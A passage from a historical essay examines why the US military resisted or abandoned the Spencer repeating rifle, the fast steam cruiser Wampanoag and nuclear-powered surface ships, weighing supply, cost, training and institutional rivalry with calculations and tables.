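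Ripley's career made him value uniformity. When he ran the Springfield armoury before the war, he worked for years to make its rifle parts interchangeable with those from Harpers Ferry. An armourer could then repair a broken Springfield with parts from another. Bunk adds that a soldier could do most repairs to a musket with the small tool supplied with it, but a damaged repeater needed a trained armourer and a much wider range of parts. The Austrian air rifle had also needed specialist gunsmiths.

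He also worried about training, and expected complicated weapons to perform badly in the hands of untested soldiers, according to Kent (2023) in *Abraham Lincoln and the Spencer Repeating Rifle*. But the musket also confused frightened men. After the Battle of Gettysburg in July 1863, Union soldiers collected 24,000 loaded muskets from the field, and 18,000 of them had two or more charges in the barrel. A soldier can hardly make that mistake with a breech-loader, so in this respect the new rifles needed less training.

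### Faster fire in wagonloads

Critics of breech-loaders feared that soldiers would shoot off all their ammunition before the decisive moment. A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. The number of wagonloads that a force uses in a day is

$$W = \frac{n \, r \, t \, w}{L}$$

where $n$ is the number of riflemen, $r$ the rounds each fires per minute, $t$ the minutes of firing in the day, $w$ the weight of a round and $L$ the load of one wagon. Take an army corps with 15,000 riflemen who each fire for 20 minutes in a day's battle, and wagons that carry 2,000 pounds. Davis gives a musket bullet as 500 grains and its powder as 60, which together make 0.08 pounds. The table uses that weight for every weapon and leaves out paper, copper and packing crates, so the true loads would be heavier.

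| Rate of fire | Rounds per man | Rounds for the corps | Wagonloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musket, 2 a minute | 40 | 600,000 | 24 |
| Repeater, 4 a minute | 80 | 1,200,000 | 48 |
| Repeater, 14 a minute | 280 | 4,200,000 | 168 |

An infantryman with a musket normally carried forty rounds, which both armies expected to last a day's fighting. The bottom row assumes that every man fires at the Spencer's full practical rate for the whole 20 minutes, which is unlikely. In his report of 9 August 1864, in *Series III Volume IV- Serial 125*, Ripley's successor, General George Ramsay, allowed 1,000 copper cartridges a year for a repeater and 500 for a single-shot weapon. He based these figures on past experience, so soldiers with repeaters apparently fired far more slowly than the mechanism allowed. His single-shot weapons were breech-loaders, though, which probably used more ammunition than muskets.

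Another 24 wagons would have inconvenienced a corps but were hardly a reason to refuse the rifle. Cartridge production was a bigger obstacle. In his letter of 15 August 1864, in *Series III Volume IV- Serial 125*, Ramsay reported 159 million musket cartridges and 6.9 million copper ones in store. Contractors were then delivering about 250,000 copper cartridges a week. One day of battle would have used nearly five weeks of deliveries at the middle rate in the table, and almost 17 weeks at the highest.

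The contracts provided for 880,000 rounds a week by the autumn. At Ramsay's allowance of 1,000 rounds a year for each rifle, that would have supplied about 46,000 repeaters, in an army of a million men. Larger orders would have attracted more manufacturers, but the new manufacturers would still have had to build the machinery first.

Spencer cartridges cost about $24 per thousand, roughly the same as Burnside cartridges and less than Smith cartridges. At that price, a year's supply for one Spencer carbine cost nearly as much as the carbine.

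### Orders under political pressure

Spencer's backers did not accept Ripley's answer. Spencer had worked for the Cheney brothers, silk manufacturers who were friends of the Secretary of the Navy, and the brothers enlisted other powerful New Englanders. One of them, the Boston financier Warren Fisher, wrote directly to Cameron, who had a reputation for corruption. On 26 December 1861, 17 days after Ripley's letter, the Ordnance Department ordered 10,000 Spencer rifles on Cameron's instructions.

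The company then delivered nothing for a year. Holt's commission cut the order to 7,500 because no rifles had arrived by the end of May 1862. The first came on 31 December 1862, and the company completed the order in June 1863.

President Abraham Lincoln also had trouble with the Spencer rifle. He told a correspondent who wanted Spencers that he had tried two, and that each had broken down so badly as to be "entirely useless in a battle". Rifles that Navy officers had inspected and bought had failed in the same way, including in the hands of the Navy's ordnance chief. The Secretary of War and the general-in-chief also opposed the purchase, and Lincoln declined to order the guns. Ripley was therefore not alone in his doubts, and a good result in one test did not guarantee a reliable rifle. The failures do not prove a flaw in the design, however, because a bad cartridge or clumsy loading can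 also jam a rifle.

Troops who received Spencers in 1863 praised them. Colonel John Wilder's mounted brigade, whose men had been ready to pay for Henry rifles, got Spencers from Ripley that spring. In June they held Hoover's Gap in Tennessee, suffering 62 casualties and inflicting 146, and the Confederate commander believed he was outnumbered five to one. That September, part of the brigade held off a division for nearly five hours at the start of the Battle of Chickamauga. Wilder's men were unusually keen, so their success is better evidence that the rifle could survive a campaign than that an average infantry regiment would have done as well with it.

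Ripley's department signed the first contract for Spencer carbines, 11,000 of them, in July 1863. On 17 August Christopher Spencer brought a rifle to the White House and showed Lincoln how to take it apart, and the next day they shot at a target together. Ripley lost his post in September. Essential Civil War Curriculum attributes this to Spencer's meetings with Lincoln, but Davis describes Ripley's departure as a retirement, and Kent writes that Lincoln rarely overruled him. Ripley was about 68, so his age may have mattered as much as the meetings.

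Ramsay did more to build up the supply of ammunition. In October 1863 the department told the Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia to plan for 20 million copper cases a year, and later raised this to 100 million. In August 1864 Ramsay expected the arsenal to start production within days, at 10,000 cartridges a day. Because of repeated delays, it made none of these cartridges before the war ended.

From May 1864 the department bought all the Spencers the company could make, and the Burnside company also began making them. Ramsay's report, in *Series III Volume IV- Serial 125*, lists 78,100 repeaters on contract, with deliveries spread over 13 months. Even if the makers kept to that schedule, about 35,000 were still undelivered when Robert E. Lee surrendered in April 1865.

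### Did Ripley prolong the war?

Essential Civil War Curriculum argues that the Union might have won in two or three years instead of four if its leaders had taken breech-loaders and repeaters more seriously. It cites the Confederate general Porter Alexander, who thought that even the breech-loaders available in 1861 could have ended the war within a year. It also presents Ripley as prejudiced. In June 1861 he called the variety of new inventions "a great evil" and claimed that the army's muskets had "no superior arms in the world". By the end of that year he had over a million muzzle-loaders on order, and his contracts with 22 private companies for 600,000 Springfields occupied workshops that could have made breech-loaders.

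Thomas and Bunk defend Ripley. Thomas grants that the Spencer was superior, but thinks Ripley was wise to give the infantry the weapons he could get quickly when he did not know how large the war would become. Bunk points out that neither repeater's maker was ready for mass production, and that the Union needed weapons in 1861 and 1862.

The delivery dates support Ripley's position on the Spencer. If he had ordered the same number in June 1861, when the Navy placed its order, and the company had taken just as long to deliver, the first rifles would have arrived in June 1862 and all 7,500 by the end of that year, enough for less than one soldier in a hundred. A much bigger order might have led to a bigger factory, but the makers would also have needed tens of millions of copper cartridges to go with the rifles. Alexander's claim fails for a similar reason, because the breech-loaders he wanted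 to give the whole infantry in 1861 did not exist.

Ripley's handling of the Sharps is harder to defend. Essential Civil War Curriculum cites the firearms historian Carl Davis, who suggests that the army could have adopted it as a second standard rifle and paid the company a fee to let other large factories make it. The Sharps fired several times as fast as a musket, and its cartridge was a simple tube of linen or paper. Federal arsenals made nearly 40 million of these cartridges during the war, so the government could already provide most of the ammunition supply that the Spencer lacked. The factories would still have needed time to tool up, and every Sharps would have displaced some muskets. But by 1863 the army could have had many more fast-firing rifles without depending on copper cartridges.

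### The return to single-shot rifles

Dyer, who had tested the Spencer in 1861, was the new Chief of Ordnance in December 1864. He declared breech-loaders greatly superior for infantry as well as cavalry, and wanted a repeater for the cavalry and a single-shot breech-loader for the infantry. The war ended before he could equip the army this way, and most of the funding ended with it. Congress cut the authorised army to about 54,000 men in 1866 and to half that number ten years later.

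The government had acquired nearly 1.5 million Springfields during the war, far more than the postwar army could use. Erskine Allin, the master armourer at Springfield, devised a way to cut away the rear of the barrel and fit a hinged block that opened like a trapdoor. This turned a muzzle-loader into a single-shot breech-loader that fired metal cartridges. The conversion cost little, and the armoury altered more than 50,000 rifles. One infantry regiment exchanged its Spencers for converted Springfields in 1868, while most of the cavalry kept Spencer carbines until a new Springfield replaced them from 1873.

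The Spencer's receiver, the part that holds the mechanism, could not take a more powerful cartridge or one longer than 1.75 inches. This mattered more on the western plains than it had in the war, because Davis judges the short cartridge ineffective at the longer ranges there. The armoury refurbished over 11,000 Spencers and gave most of them a catch that blocked the magazine, so that soldiers could fire single shots and keep the magazine's seven rounds in reserve.

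The Army later considered another repeater but kept the single-shot Springfield. In field trials of four single-shot rifles in 1871, 84 of the 95 commanders who expressed a preference chose the Springfield. None chose the Ward-Burton, whose parts broke nearly six times as often as the Springfield's. In 1872 a board found that recruits could fire a magazine version of the Ward-Burton about 23 times a minute, compared with fewer than nine for the Springfield. The board recommended the Springfield for general issue and a small field trial of the repeater. Dyer refused the trial because Congress had paid for only one system.

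The army tried the Hotchkiss repeater in the field after 1878. One fort sent back 28, of which 27 had cracked or broken stocks and only 10 had bolts that would open. In the 1880s, the next board considered three more repeaters, including an improved Hotchkiss, but was not convinced by any of them. The army finally chose a repeater for general issue, the Krag-Jørgensen, in 1892, when it also wanted a rifle for the new smokeless powder.

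This history weakens the argument that Ripley's prejudice kept repeaters from the infantry. He had been out of office for almost thirty years by 1892, Dyer had admired the Spencer, and the shortage of metal cartridges was over. Later officers held back repeaters mainly because budgets were tight, the army had surplus muskets, and the repeaters broke.

But those reasons do not show that Ripley's letter of 1861 was right. He argued for muzzle-loaders because the army had to arm a million men at once, a need that ended in 1865. The army then converted its muskets to breech-loaders as soon as it could do so cheaply, and the self-primed metal cartridge that he had called special became its ordinary ammunition.

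## The steam cruiser USS Wampanoag, 1868 to 1869

In February 1868, the US Navy's new steam cruiser Wampanoag averaged about 16.6 knots for 38 hours in rough weather. No other ship afloat was as fast. The Navy took it out of service that May, and in 1869 a board under Rear Admiral Louis Goldsborough found its engine unsuitable for a warship. The ship burned more coal than the Navy could easily supply or pay for, so old sailors' dislike of steam was probably not the only reason.

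The idea for the ship dates from 1863, when Confederate raiders built in English yards were destroying Union merchant ships and the Union feared that Britain might enter the war. Benjamin Isherwood, the Navy's Engineer in Chief, knew that the Union could not match the Royal Navy in battle. He proposed eight cruisers that would attack British merchant shipping and outrun any warship they could not beat.

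### A hull built around an engine

Isherwood worked in an unusual order, first laying out the space for the engines and coal bunkers and then having a naval constructor draw a hull around them, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Benjamin Franklin Isherwood* (1941), an admiring biography. The hull was 335 feet long and only 45 feet wide. Ralph Gurley, in his 1937 account of the ship for the U.S. Naval Institute, explains that nobody would have chosen this shape for a sailing ship, which needs breadth to carry a large area of sail.

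The engine had two cylinders, each 100 inches across, with pistons that travelled four feet. To drive the propeller directly, pistons of that size would have had to move fast enough to shake the wooden hull badly. Isherwood ran them slowly and put a huge wooden-toothed gear between the engine and the propeller, so that the propeller turned 2.04 times for each double stroke. The Navy Secretary's report for 1869 lists eight boilers. Other accounts list twelve, perhaps because they also count the superheaters, which heated the steam further after it left the main boilers.

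Engineers also disagreed about how to use the steam. If a valve cuts off the supply when the piston has covered a fraction $c$ of its stroke, the steam already in the cylinder expands and keeps pushing. Many engineers assumed that steam behaved like a perfect gas, whose pressure falls in proportion as its volume grows. On that assumption, and ignoring the pressure on the other side of the piston, the work from each pound of steam is proportional to

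$$1 + \ln\frac{1}{c}$$

Isherwood cut off the steam at two thirds of the stroke, which in theory gives 1.41 times the work of the same steam used without expansion. A cut-off at one sixth would give 2.79 times, or nearly twice the work Isherwood got from the same coal. Edward Dickerson, a lawyer who had taken up engine design, believed in early cut-off, and his friends in Congress helped him win the contract for one of the eight ships.

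But Isherwood had already tested the theory in the winter of 1860 to 1861, when he and three colleagues ran the engine of the warship Michigan at different cut-offs and measured the steam it used. Beyond a certain point, more expansion made the engine less economical, because some of the steam condensed in the cylinder. Dickerson's ship, the Idaho, reached 8.27 knots in 1866, but its contract required 15. Two other ships, one with engines by John Ericsson, the designer of the ironclad Monitor, and one with engines by a private firm, missed the required speed by about two knots or less.

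### The trial and the coal it took

The Wampanoag ran its trial down the coast from New Jersey to Georgia, covering 633 nautical miles in 38 hours and reaching 17.75 knots. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Wampanoag I (ScFr)*, no other American naval vessel equalled this for 21 years. English engineering journals suggested that sails and a following wind had helped, which Isherwood angrily denied. A reappraisal in 1927 found that the distance might have been overstated by up to 30 miles. Even with that correction, the average speed would be 15.9 knots, about a knot above the best sea speed previously known.

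The officers who judged the trial reported that the ship was "not equaled for speed or economy by that of any seagoing screw steamer" and could easily keep up its maximum performance across the Atlantic.

The coal figures make that last claim doubtful. Frank Bennett, who wrote a history of the steam navy in 1896, put the ship's consumption at 136 tons a day. The distance it could steam, in nautical miles, was

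$$R = 24\,v\,\frac{C}{q}$$

where $v$ is the speed in knots, $C$ the coal on board in tons and $q$ the tons burned per day. The design allowed for 700 tons of coal, but the warship historian David Brown doubts that there was room for so much, and a sister ship carried only 380 tons even after the Navy had taken out some of its machinery. Marine Review (1909) printed the recollections of Herbert Felton, a draughtsman at the works that built the Wampanoag's engines, who remembered its coal space as "very much cramped".

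The table assumes that consumption was 136 tons at full speed and that it rises with the cube of speed, a common rule of thumb for ships. This understates consumption at lower speeds, because a large engine wastes a larger share of its steam at low power.

| Speed in knots | Tons of coal a day | Range on 700 tons | Range on 380 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 | 136 | 2,050 miles | 1,110 miles |
| 12 | 51 | 3,900 miles | 2,100 miles |
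| 8.3 | 17 | 8,200 miles | 4,500 miles |

New York is roughly 2,800 nautical miles from Ireland, so at full speed the Wampanoag would have run out of coal about 750 miles short. With full bunkers it could have crossed comfortably at 12 knots, but that speed was not exceptional.

### What a steam fleet needed

A sailing warship could stay at sea until its food and water ran out. A steamer also needed coal wherever it went, and Gurley notes that the United States had no coaling stations in the Far East, where its commerce most needed protection.

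Such a station was expensive to keep supplied. Woods (2024) explains in *The Collier Problem* that steamships of the period burned too much coal to deliver it economically over long distances, so sailing ships had to carry it to the stations. He cites an estimate that the British P&O line needed 170 sailing colliers to supply 50 steamers. A navy that gave up sail therefore still relied on other owners' sailing ships to deliver its coal, and it also needed wharves and a budget for coal at overseas prices.

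The voyage from New York round Cape Horn to Coronel, a coaling port in Chile, was 8,141 nautical miles. At full speed the Wampanoag would have burned four full loads of coal on the way, even by the larger estimate of its bunker capacity. Steamers could buy coal at places such as Montevideo, but as late as 1912 it cost so much there that most companies gave up cargo space to carry their own. The Wampanoag had little room for extra coal. It could have made long voyages mostly under sail, but then its large engine would have been dead weight for weeks.

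Supply would have been harder still in the war for which Isherwood designed the ship. British ports would have been closed to it, and neutral ports could sell a warship at war only enough coal to reach the nearest home or allied port. Isherwood planned for the cruisers to use their sails while they searched for victims and to take coal from the ships they captured. He had some reason to expect to find it, since sailing ships often carried coal. In Lloyd's records of ships lost between 1900 and 1904, about a quarter of the sailing vessels whose cargo is known were carrying coal. But the plan needed a ship that sailed well, and the Wampanoag sailed poorly because of its narrow hull and the drag of its four-bladed propeller.

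Engineers were scarce too. In July 1863, Rear Admiral David Farragut complained to the Navy Department that new ships reached him in no better condition than ships worn out by long cruising. Most needed five to eight days before they could go to sea again. He blamed the rapid growth of the engineer corps, writing that most engineers "know very little of their duties" and that neglect was ruining the engines.

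Isherwood responded by making engines that could survive bad handling. One critic calculated that the piston rods in his wartime gunboats were 2.78 times as strong as they needed to be. The engines were heavy, but they kept running. He in effect used extra iron to make up for missing training, which was sensible in a gunboat near its base. If he built the Wampanoag on the same principle, the extra iron left less weight for the coal that a long-range cruiser needed.

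The ship would also have needed skilled repair. Its wooden gear teeth wore down by five eighths of an inch on the first voyage, so a long cruise would have required spare teeth and a workshop able to fit them. Congress paid for very little dockyard work after the war. In 1880 a House committee found that most of the fleet's warships could no longer fire a gun.

### What the Goldsborough board found

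The Navy had stopped using the Wampanoag well before the Goldsborough board met. The ship served as flagship of the North Atlantic Fleet for about six weeks in the spring of 1868 and left commission on 5 May. The board reviewed it in 1869 as part of a wider survey of what to do with the ships left over from the war. Its instructions were to judge whether these ships were suitable as warships, "taking into consideration power, economy and efficiency".

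The board concluded that the engine appeared to have only one of these qualities, power. It objected to the weight and size of the machinery, the heavy use of coal, the small bunkers and the sail rig. It also thought the hull was too narrow for its length, which made the ship roll and strain. It calculated that the engines, boilers and coal took up 84 percent of the weight the hull could carry, leaving 16 percent for masts, sails, anchors, guns, food and water.

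The two boards may have meant different things by economy, which would explain why this verdict seems to contradict the trial officers' praise. The trial officers compared the Wampanoag with other steamers and were probably impressed by the speed it got from its coal. Goldsborough's board had to consider how much coal the ship burned in total, which could be far too much even if it used each ton efficiently.

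The board's proposed alterations are harder to defend. It wanted to replace the four-bladed propeller with a two-bladed one that could be hidden behind the sternpost under sail. That was reasonable for a ship meant to sail most of the time, but the board also claimed that the change would not reduce the ship's speed. It also wanted to remove the main gear to make room for a mast, but without the gear the same engine would have turned the propeller only half as fast. It saw no use for the superheating boilers either, although hotter steam reduces the condensation that Isherwood had measured in the Michigan.

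The Secretary of the Navy ordered four of the eight boilers removed to make more room for coal, stores and the crew. He had already renamed the ship Florida. It lay idle in New York until March 1874, when the Navy moved it to New London, Connecticut, to house recruits and hold stores. It rotted there until the Navy sold it on 27 February 1885.

### Prejudice, professional rivalry or coal?

The historian Elting Morison gave the most influential reading of the case in *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966). He thought the board was defending a way of life more than weighing the ship's merits. Its members feared that serving in steamers would not make sailors as bold and capable as serving under sail had. Morison did not share their verdict on the ship, but he took their fear seriously because they had seen that a machine could change the society on board.

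They were right about that. An essay on coal by the Naval History and Heritage Command describes how, by 1898, gangs of men worked for hours to load a warship's bunkers. On the battleship Oregon, the furnace rooms were so hot that men fell unconscious and shipmates had to carry them out. This was not necessarily a reason to keep sails, since seamen had also been falling from masts for centuries.

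A coal shortage would not explain why the board wrote about the character of sailors, so Morison was surely right that the board cared about more than supply. The Navy's later rules also suggest this. One order required full sail power in all new ships, and a regulation a year later told captains to use steam only when "absolutely necessary" and to record their reasons in the log in red ink. Yet a navy short of money for coal might have issued similar rules, though perhaps without requiring red ink. Morison allowed for this in a later essay, American Heritage's *Inventing a Modern Navy* (2025). He still described officers trying "to retain an understandable order", but he also mentioned politicians who wanted the cheapest possible navy, and he wrote that nobody knew what to do with the Wampanoag in peacetime.

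Lance Buhl and William McBride look instead at who controlled the profession. Line officers commanded ships, while engineers belonged to a separate corps with lower standing. When the Navy's first engineer, Charles Haswell, went to sea, nobody knew where he should eat. The Navy let him eat with the officers partly because his father had been a diplomat. According to FitzSimonds's (2002) review of *Technological Change and the United States Navy, 1865–1945*, McBride argues that senior officers tend to resist a technology that would transfer power to people with different skills.

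The board wrote that the ship showed the value of "consulting, instead of ignoring, experienced naval minds", which fits this account well. Isherwood had won approval for the hull over the protests of the Navy's other bureaus, and their resentment evidently lasted. By 1870 he was at the Mare Island yard in California. A fellow engineer said the Navy had "banished" him there.

But three of the five board members were engineers: Edward Robie, John Moore and Isaac Newton. Their signatures on the report cannot be explained by a simple contest between line officers and engineers. They may have disliked Isherwood or had technical objections. Gurley, who is fair to the board on coal and money, still thinks that hostility to Isherwood affected its conclusions. That seems likely, especially where the board dismissed parts of the engine whose purpose it did not understand. This is a narrower charge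 than the claim that line officers rejected steam to protect their rank.

Money, coal and the lack of a wartime mission explain the timing best. The ship went out of service a year before the board condemned it. By then Congress had cut the budget, and the war the ship was meant for had not come. The same factors also explain the attention to bunkers and the official reason for removing the boilers. The navy expected to spend years showing the flag in distant ports, so it had little use for a ship that could steam at full speed for five days.

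The Navy turned back to steam before the country had solved its coaling problem, which suggests that the lack of coaling stations alone had not kept it under sail. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Our New Cruisers* records that in 1881 the Secretary appointed fifteen officers from the constructing and executive branches to plan new ships. Two years later Congress authorised four steel steamers, all of which still carried sails. The country was still looking for overseas stations in the 1890s, and it bought its first colliers during the war with Spain in 1898.

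By the 1880s more money was available and engines got more work from their coal. By Woods's figures, a merchant steamer cost more to run than a sailing ship beyond 2,500 nautical miles in 1850 and beyond 8,600 in 1890. A drawing of 1877, reproduced by NavSource, compares the Wampanoag's machinery with that of the newer Trenton and of the Tennessee, a sister of the Wampanoag that the Navy had fitted with new engines. It emphasises how much weight, space and labour the newer machinery saved. The drawing apparently came from the shipbuilder John Roach, who had engines to sell, but engines were undoubtedly improving. Ships with better engines could go further between coaling stations, so a navy needed fewer stations.

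Britain responded to the Wampanoag by building HMS Inconstant, a fast cruiser based on a similar idea. The Royal Navy could load coal at ports across the British Empire. This suggests that fast cruisers were a sound idea, but that the Wampanoag was unusually ill-suited to the US Navy of 1869.

The Navy therefore had good reason to lay up the ship but not to alter it, since the alterations took away its speed without producing a sailing ship that anybody wanted. The Navy could have left the machinery alone and kept the ship for an emergency, but only for a few years, because wooden hulls decayed quickly. In 1869, inspectors judged the hull of the Neshaminy, an unfinished sister ship, not worth repairing.

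### Engineers after the Wampanoag

As machinery spread through the fleet, the Navy needed engineers in more of its work. Economists have studied how the officers assigned to each ship in the later nineteenth century varied with its size and age. Engineers served disproportionately in newer and larger ships, which had more advanced machinery, while line officers worked more with unskilled men. After accounting for a ship's other features, the economists found no clear link between its speed and its number of engineers. The Navy usually decided on its ships long before it assigned their crews, so the machinery probably determined the demand for engineers rather than the reverse.

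It is not clear that the supply of engineers kept up with demand. An article in The Marine Record, written when the newest engines expanded their steam in three or four stages, reported 4.13 line officers for every engineer. It said that no naval boiler in 1864 had carried more than about 40 pounds of pressure per square inch, whereas boilers now carried 160 or more. One engineer in charge had once been able to watch all of a ship's machinery, but in most ships the machinery now filled at least four watertight compartments.

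At the end of the century, the Navy merged its engineers with the line and trained officers for both kinds of work. Hiring many more specialists instead would have left the people who ran a ship's machinery and the people who commanded it with even less in common. The Navy phased in the merger, which gave older officers time to retire without having to learn a second profession.

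## Nuclear-powered ships: accepted for submarines, given up for cruisers and cargo

A nuclear ship can steam for years without refuelling, so it does not need the coaling stations that the Wampanoag lacked, but it does need specialised support that few ports or shipyards can provide. The US Navy built that support for its submarines and still maintains it. The Navy also bought nine nuclear cruisers but retired them all in the 1990s, and the US government gave up its only nuclear cargo ship, NS Savannah, after about eight years. The reactors worked in all three kinds of ship, so reactor failure does not explain the different outcomes.

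### What a ship's reactor needs

The Savannah's power plant was typical. Water under high pressure carried heat from the reactor to two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, and the steam drove the turbines. The crew had to understand radiation and reactor behaviour as well as steam engineering. A reactor still gives off heat after it shuts down, so somebody has to watch it in port.

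Few shipyards can work on a ship's nuclear plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Nuclear-Powered Surface Ships* (2011) quotes the head of the Navy's reactor programme, who said that Newport News, the Virginia yard that builds the Navy's carriers, had 769 people in nuclear engineering, 533 in control and quality assurance, and almost 2,500 in nuclear production. A yard new to nuclear work would have to find, train and certify a similar workforce, and it would need special docks, cranes and fuel stores. The work is also more expensive. GAO's *Nuclear-powered ships*, an audit that dealt mainly with the Puget Sound Naval Shipyard, found that a day of nuclear labour cost 25 percent more than a day of other labour, and its overhead was about 60 percent higher.

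The fuel lasts for years, but only a qualified yard can replace it. According to Defense Media Network, by-products of the reaction build up and poison the reactor before it has used all its uranium. After the ship retires, the spent fuel and contaminated machinery need safe disposal. GAO's *Navy Aircraft Carriers* (1998) gives a Navy estimate of $819 million to $955 million for disposing of the first Nimitz-class nuclear carrier, compared with about $53 million for a conventional carrier.

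A nuclear ship also needs permission from foreign governments to enter their ports. The Navy has largely obtained this permission, and says its nuclear ships are welcome in over 150 ports in more than 50 countries. The owner of a single merchant ship has much less bargaining power.

### Rickover's organisation and the submarines

Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor programme from its start in 1948 until 1982. His office, Naval Reactors, belonged to both the Navy and the civilian atomic energy agency, and was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. The same people could therefore order a reactor, decide who would operate it and inspect the result.

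The Atomic Energy Commission hired Westinghouse in December 1948 to design, build and test a submarine reactor. Westinghouse built a full-size prototype in the Idaho desert, which was running in 1953, well over a year before the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, went to sea in January 1955. The prototype let engineers find faults on land, and the submarine's crew learned to run the plant on it before going to sea.

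Rickover interviewed officer candidates himself and rejected many of them. Those he accepted spent about six months in a classroom and another six operating a prototype reactor ashore, and then had to qualify again on their own ship. Enlisted operators followed a similar course. Examiners later boarded the ships to test the crews, and a crew that failed could not run its reactor until it had improved. During the Civil War, by contrast, the Navy expanded its engineer corps first, and Farragut complained about the engineers afterwards.

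This training was expensive. If a sailor spends one year of a six-year enlistment in training, the Navy has to pay six people for every five it has at sea. It also had to pay them more: in the late 1990s, according to GAO, nuclear-qualified officers received up to $12,000 a year more than officers in other jobs, and enlisted operators about $1,800 more. Shipbuilders could not depart from approved plans without the government's consent, which added to the overhead.

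The Navy accepted these costs because a submarine gained more from a reactor than any other ship did. A diesel engine needs air, so a diesel submarine ran on batteries when fully submerged and had to come up regularly to recharge them. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine can stay down for as long as its food and crew hold out. A cruiser gained less because a tanker could already refuel it at sea, whereas no supply ship could have let a diesel submarine stay submerged that long.

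Elmer Staats, who headed GAO, records in *Nuclear or Conventional Power for Surface Combatant Ships?* (1977) that nuclear submarines met some opposition at first but won wide acceptance because the gain was so obvious. He tried to set out both sides of the argument over surface ships without choosing between them. In the submarine classes the Navy compared in the 1960s, nuclear and diesel boats had crews of almost the same size, so nuclear submarines avoided the extra crew costs that later counted against the cruisers. Over that decade, the other running costs of nuclear boats fell relative to those of similar diesel boats. Since 1990, all of the Navy's combat submarines have been nuclear.

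### The cruisers the Navy chose not to keep

The Navy bought nuclear cruisers to escort its nuclear carriers. A nuclear carrier gains little from its reactor if its escorts keep running short of oil. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, the carrier Enterprise and its escorts mostly kept to 15 knots in the Indian Ocean, although Soviet warships were close by. The American commander, whom Staats quotes, blamed the other ships' limited fuel supply.

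Congress wanted nuclear escorts more than the Pentagon did. It insisted on a reactor for the cruiser Truxtun in the 1962 shipbuilding programme, and in 1974 it required nuclear power for major warships in the strike forces unless the President found this contrary to the national interest. President Gerald Ford made that finding in 1976 and proposed eight conventional destroyers and two nuclear cruisers. Comptroller General Elmer Staats put the cost at $7.4 billion after correcting an error. The all-nuclear alternative was seven cruisers for $8.5 billion.

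These totals overstate the cost of the reactor. For the second ship of each class, the proposed cruiser cost about 80 percent more than the destroyer, but it was nearly twice as large and carried more weapons. It cost 30 percent more than a hypothetical conventional cruiser with the same weapons, both to buy and over its whole life. It needed a crew of 513 instead of 392, and its overhauls would have cost about 80 percent more, even excluding the cost of the new fuel.

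The main objection was that the Navy would have fewer ships. The Pentagon estimated that, for the same money, an all-nuclear programme would provide 25 to 35 fewer cruisers, frigates or destroyers. In Staats's example, a carrier with three nuclear escorts costs as much as a carrier with four conventional ones. If missiles put two escorts out of action, the conventional group has two left and the nuclear group has one.

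The Navy bought no more nuclear cruisers after fiscal year 1975. It needed a ship for Aegis, a new air-defence system, and considered two nuclear designs. According to the Congressional Research Service, one would have cost twice as much as a conventional ship and the other 30 to 50 percent more, so the Navy put Aegis on a conventional destroyer hull. Rickover, the nuclear programme's patron, was still in office, so his departure does not explain the decision.

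The ships already in service were expensive to keep. GAO compared the depot maintenance that different warships needed. It counted the work in total days of labour, so ten people working for one day make ten days:

| Type of ship | Share of time in depot maintenance | Work after a typical deployment | Work in a complex overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cruiser or destroyer | 16% | 10,000 days | 48,000 days |
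| Nuclear cruiser | 24% | 38,000 days | 350,000 days |
| Conventional carrier | 25% | 45,000 days | 376,000 days |
| Nuclear carrier | 29% | 162,000 days | 289,000 days |

Overhauling a nuclear cruiser took seven times as much labour as overhauling a conventional escort, and nearly as much as overhauling a conventional carrier roughly seven times the cruiser's size. The cruiser's figure may include refuelling, which would make the comparison less fair, but the cruiser also needed almost four times as much work as the escort after an ordinary deployment.

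GAO states that the Navy decommissioned most of its remaining nuclear cruisers early because they were not cost-effective to operate and maintain. When GAO asked for the reasoning behind retiring the ships at an average age of 17, the Pentagon could not support it and instead sent Navy papers that praised the ships. The papers claimed that an upgrade would keep the cruisers' air defences comparable to Aegis for more than ten years, and that no other escorts could accompany a nuclear carrier without holding it back.

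The average of 17 years is also misleading if it is meant to cover all nine ships. By the dates in the Congressional Research Service's list, they served an average of about 24 years. The 17-year figure fits the four ships of the Virginia class, which retired after 16 to 19 years. Staats wrote in 1977 that new nuclear escorts would carry 15 years' fuel, so the Navy probably retired the Virginias when it would otherwise have had to pay to refuel them. The Long Beach and the Bainbridge, the two oldest, had served for 34 years, so their retirement needs no special explanation.

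The Navy was also shrinking as the Cold War ended, and it retired old ships of every kind. In 1990 the U.S. Naval Institute listed the Bainbridge and the Truxtun for retirement, along with 11 conventional destroyers and eight nuclear submarines. The cruisers' speed had lost some of its value too. Defense Media Network explains that fast Soviet submarines had forced carrier groups to slow to between 20 and 25 knots so that their escorts could use sonar, and some officers then doubted whether higher speed was worth paying for. In *The BBG-1 argument is obscuring the long-running requirement for capability*, a commentary on naval shipbuilding, cdrsalamander (2026) says that "accountants" stopped plans to give some of the cruisers Aegis. Aegis would have been a second large expense on top of the fuel.

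Cost seems the best explanation for why the Navy gave up the Virginia-class cruisers, because the ships were young and the Navy still thought highly of them. The smaller budget made the cost matter more. The Navy had the schools, yards and inspectors to support nuclear ships, and used them for submarines and carriers, but decided that a cruiser was a poor use of them.

The advantage of a nuclear surface ship depended on how well the Navy could supply conventional ships with oil. In 1970, during a crisis in Jordan, the conventional carrier John F. Kennedy had to save fuel on a 4,000-mile voyage to the eastern Mediterranean. Staats reports that a nuclear group could have arrived about two days earlier. But GAO calculated in 1998 that over 12,000 miles at 28 knots, a conventional carrier would arrive only six hours after a nuclear one, because it could refuel on the way. By then the Navy had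 fast supply ships and more than 22 fuel depots around the world. It needed them for nuclear carriers too, since their aircraft still used fuel. In the Gulf War, the one nuclear carrier took on aviation fuel every 3.3 days, compared with about every three days for the conventional carriers.

The Navy kept its nuclear carriers, although the same reasoning perhaps applied to them. GAO estimated that a nuclear carrier cost $22.2 billion over 50 years and a conventional one $14.1 billion, and found that both did their jobs well. The Pentagon replied that GAO had priced an old and less capable conventional ship, and that the real difference was about $4 billion. That is still a lot of money, but a carrier can absorb the extra support more easily than a cruiser. A nuclear carrier needed about 130 more people to run its machinery, or about 4 percent of a ship's company of nearly 3,400. The planned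 nuclear cruiser would have needed 121 more people than a conventional ship with a crew of 392, an increase of 31 percent.

### NS Savannah

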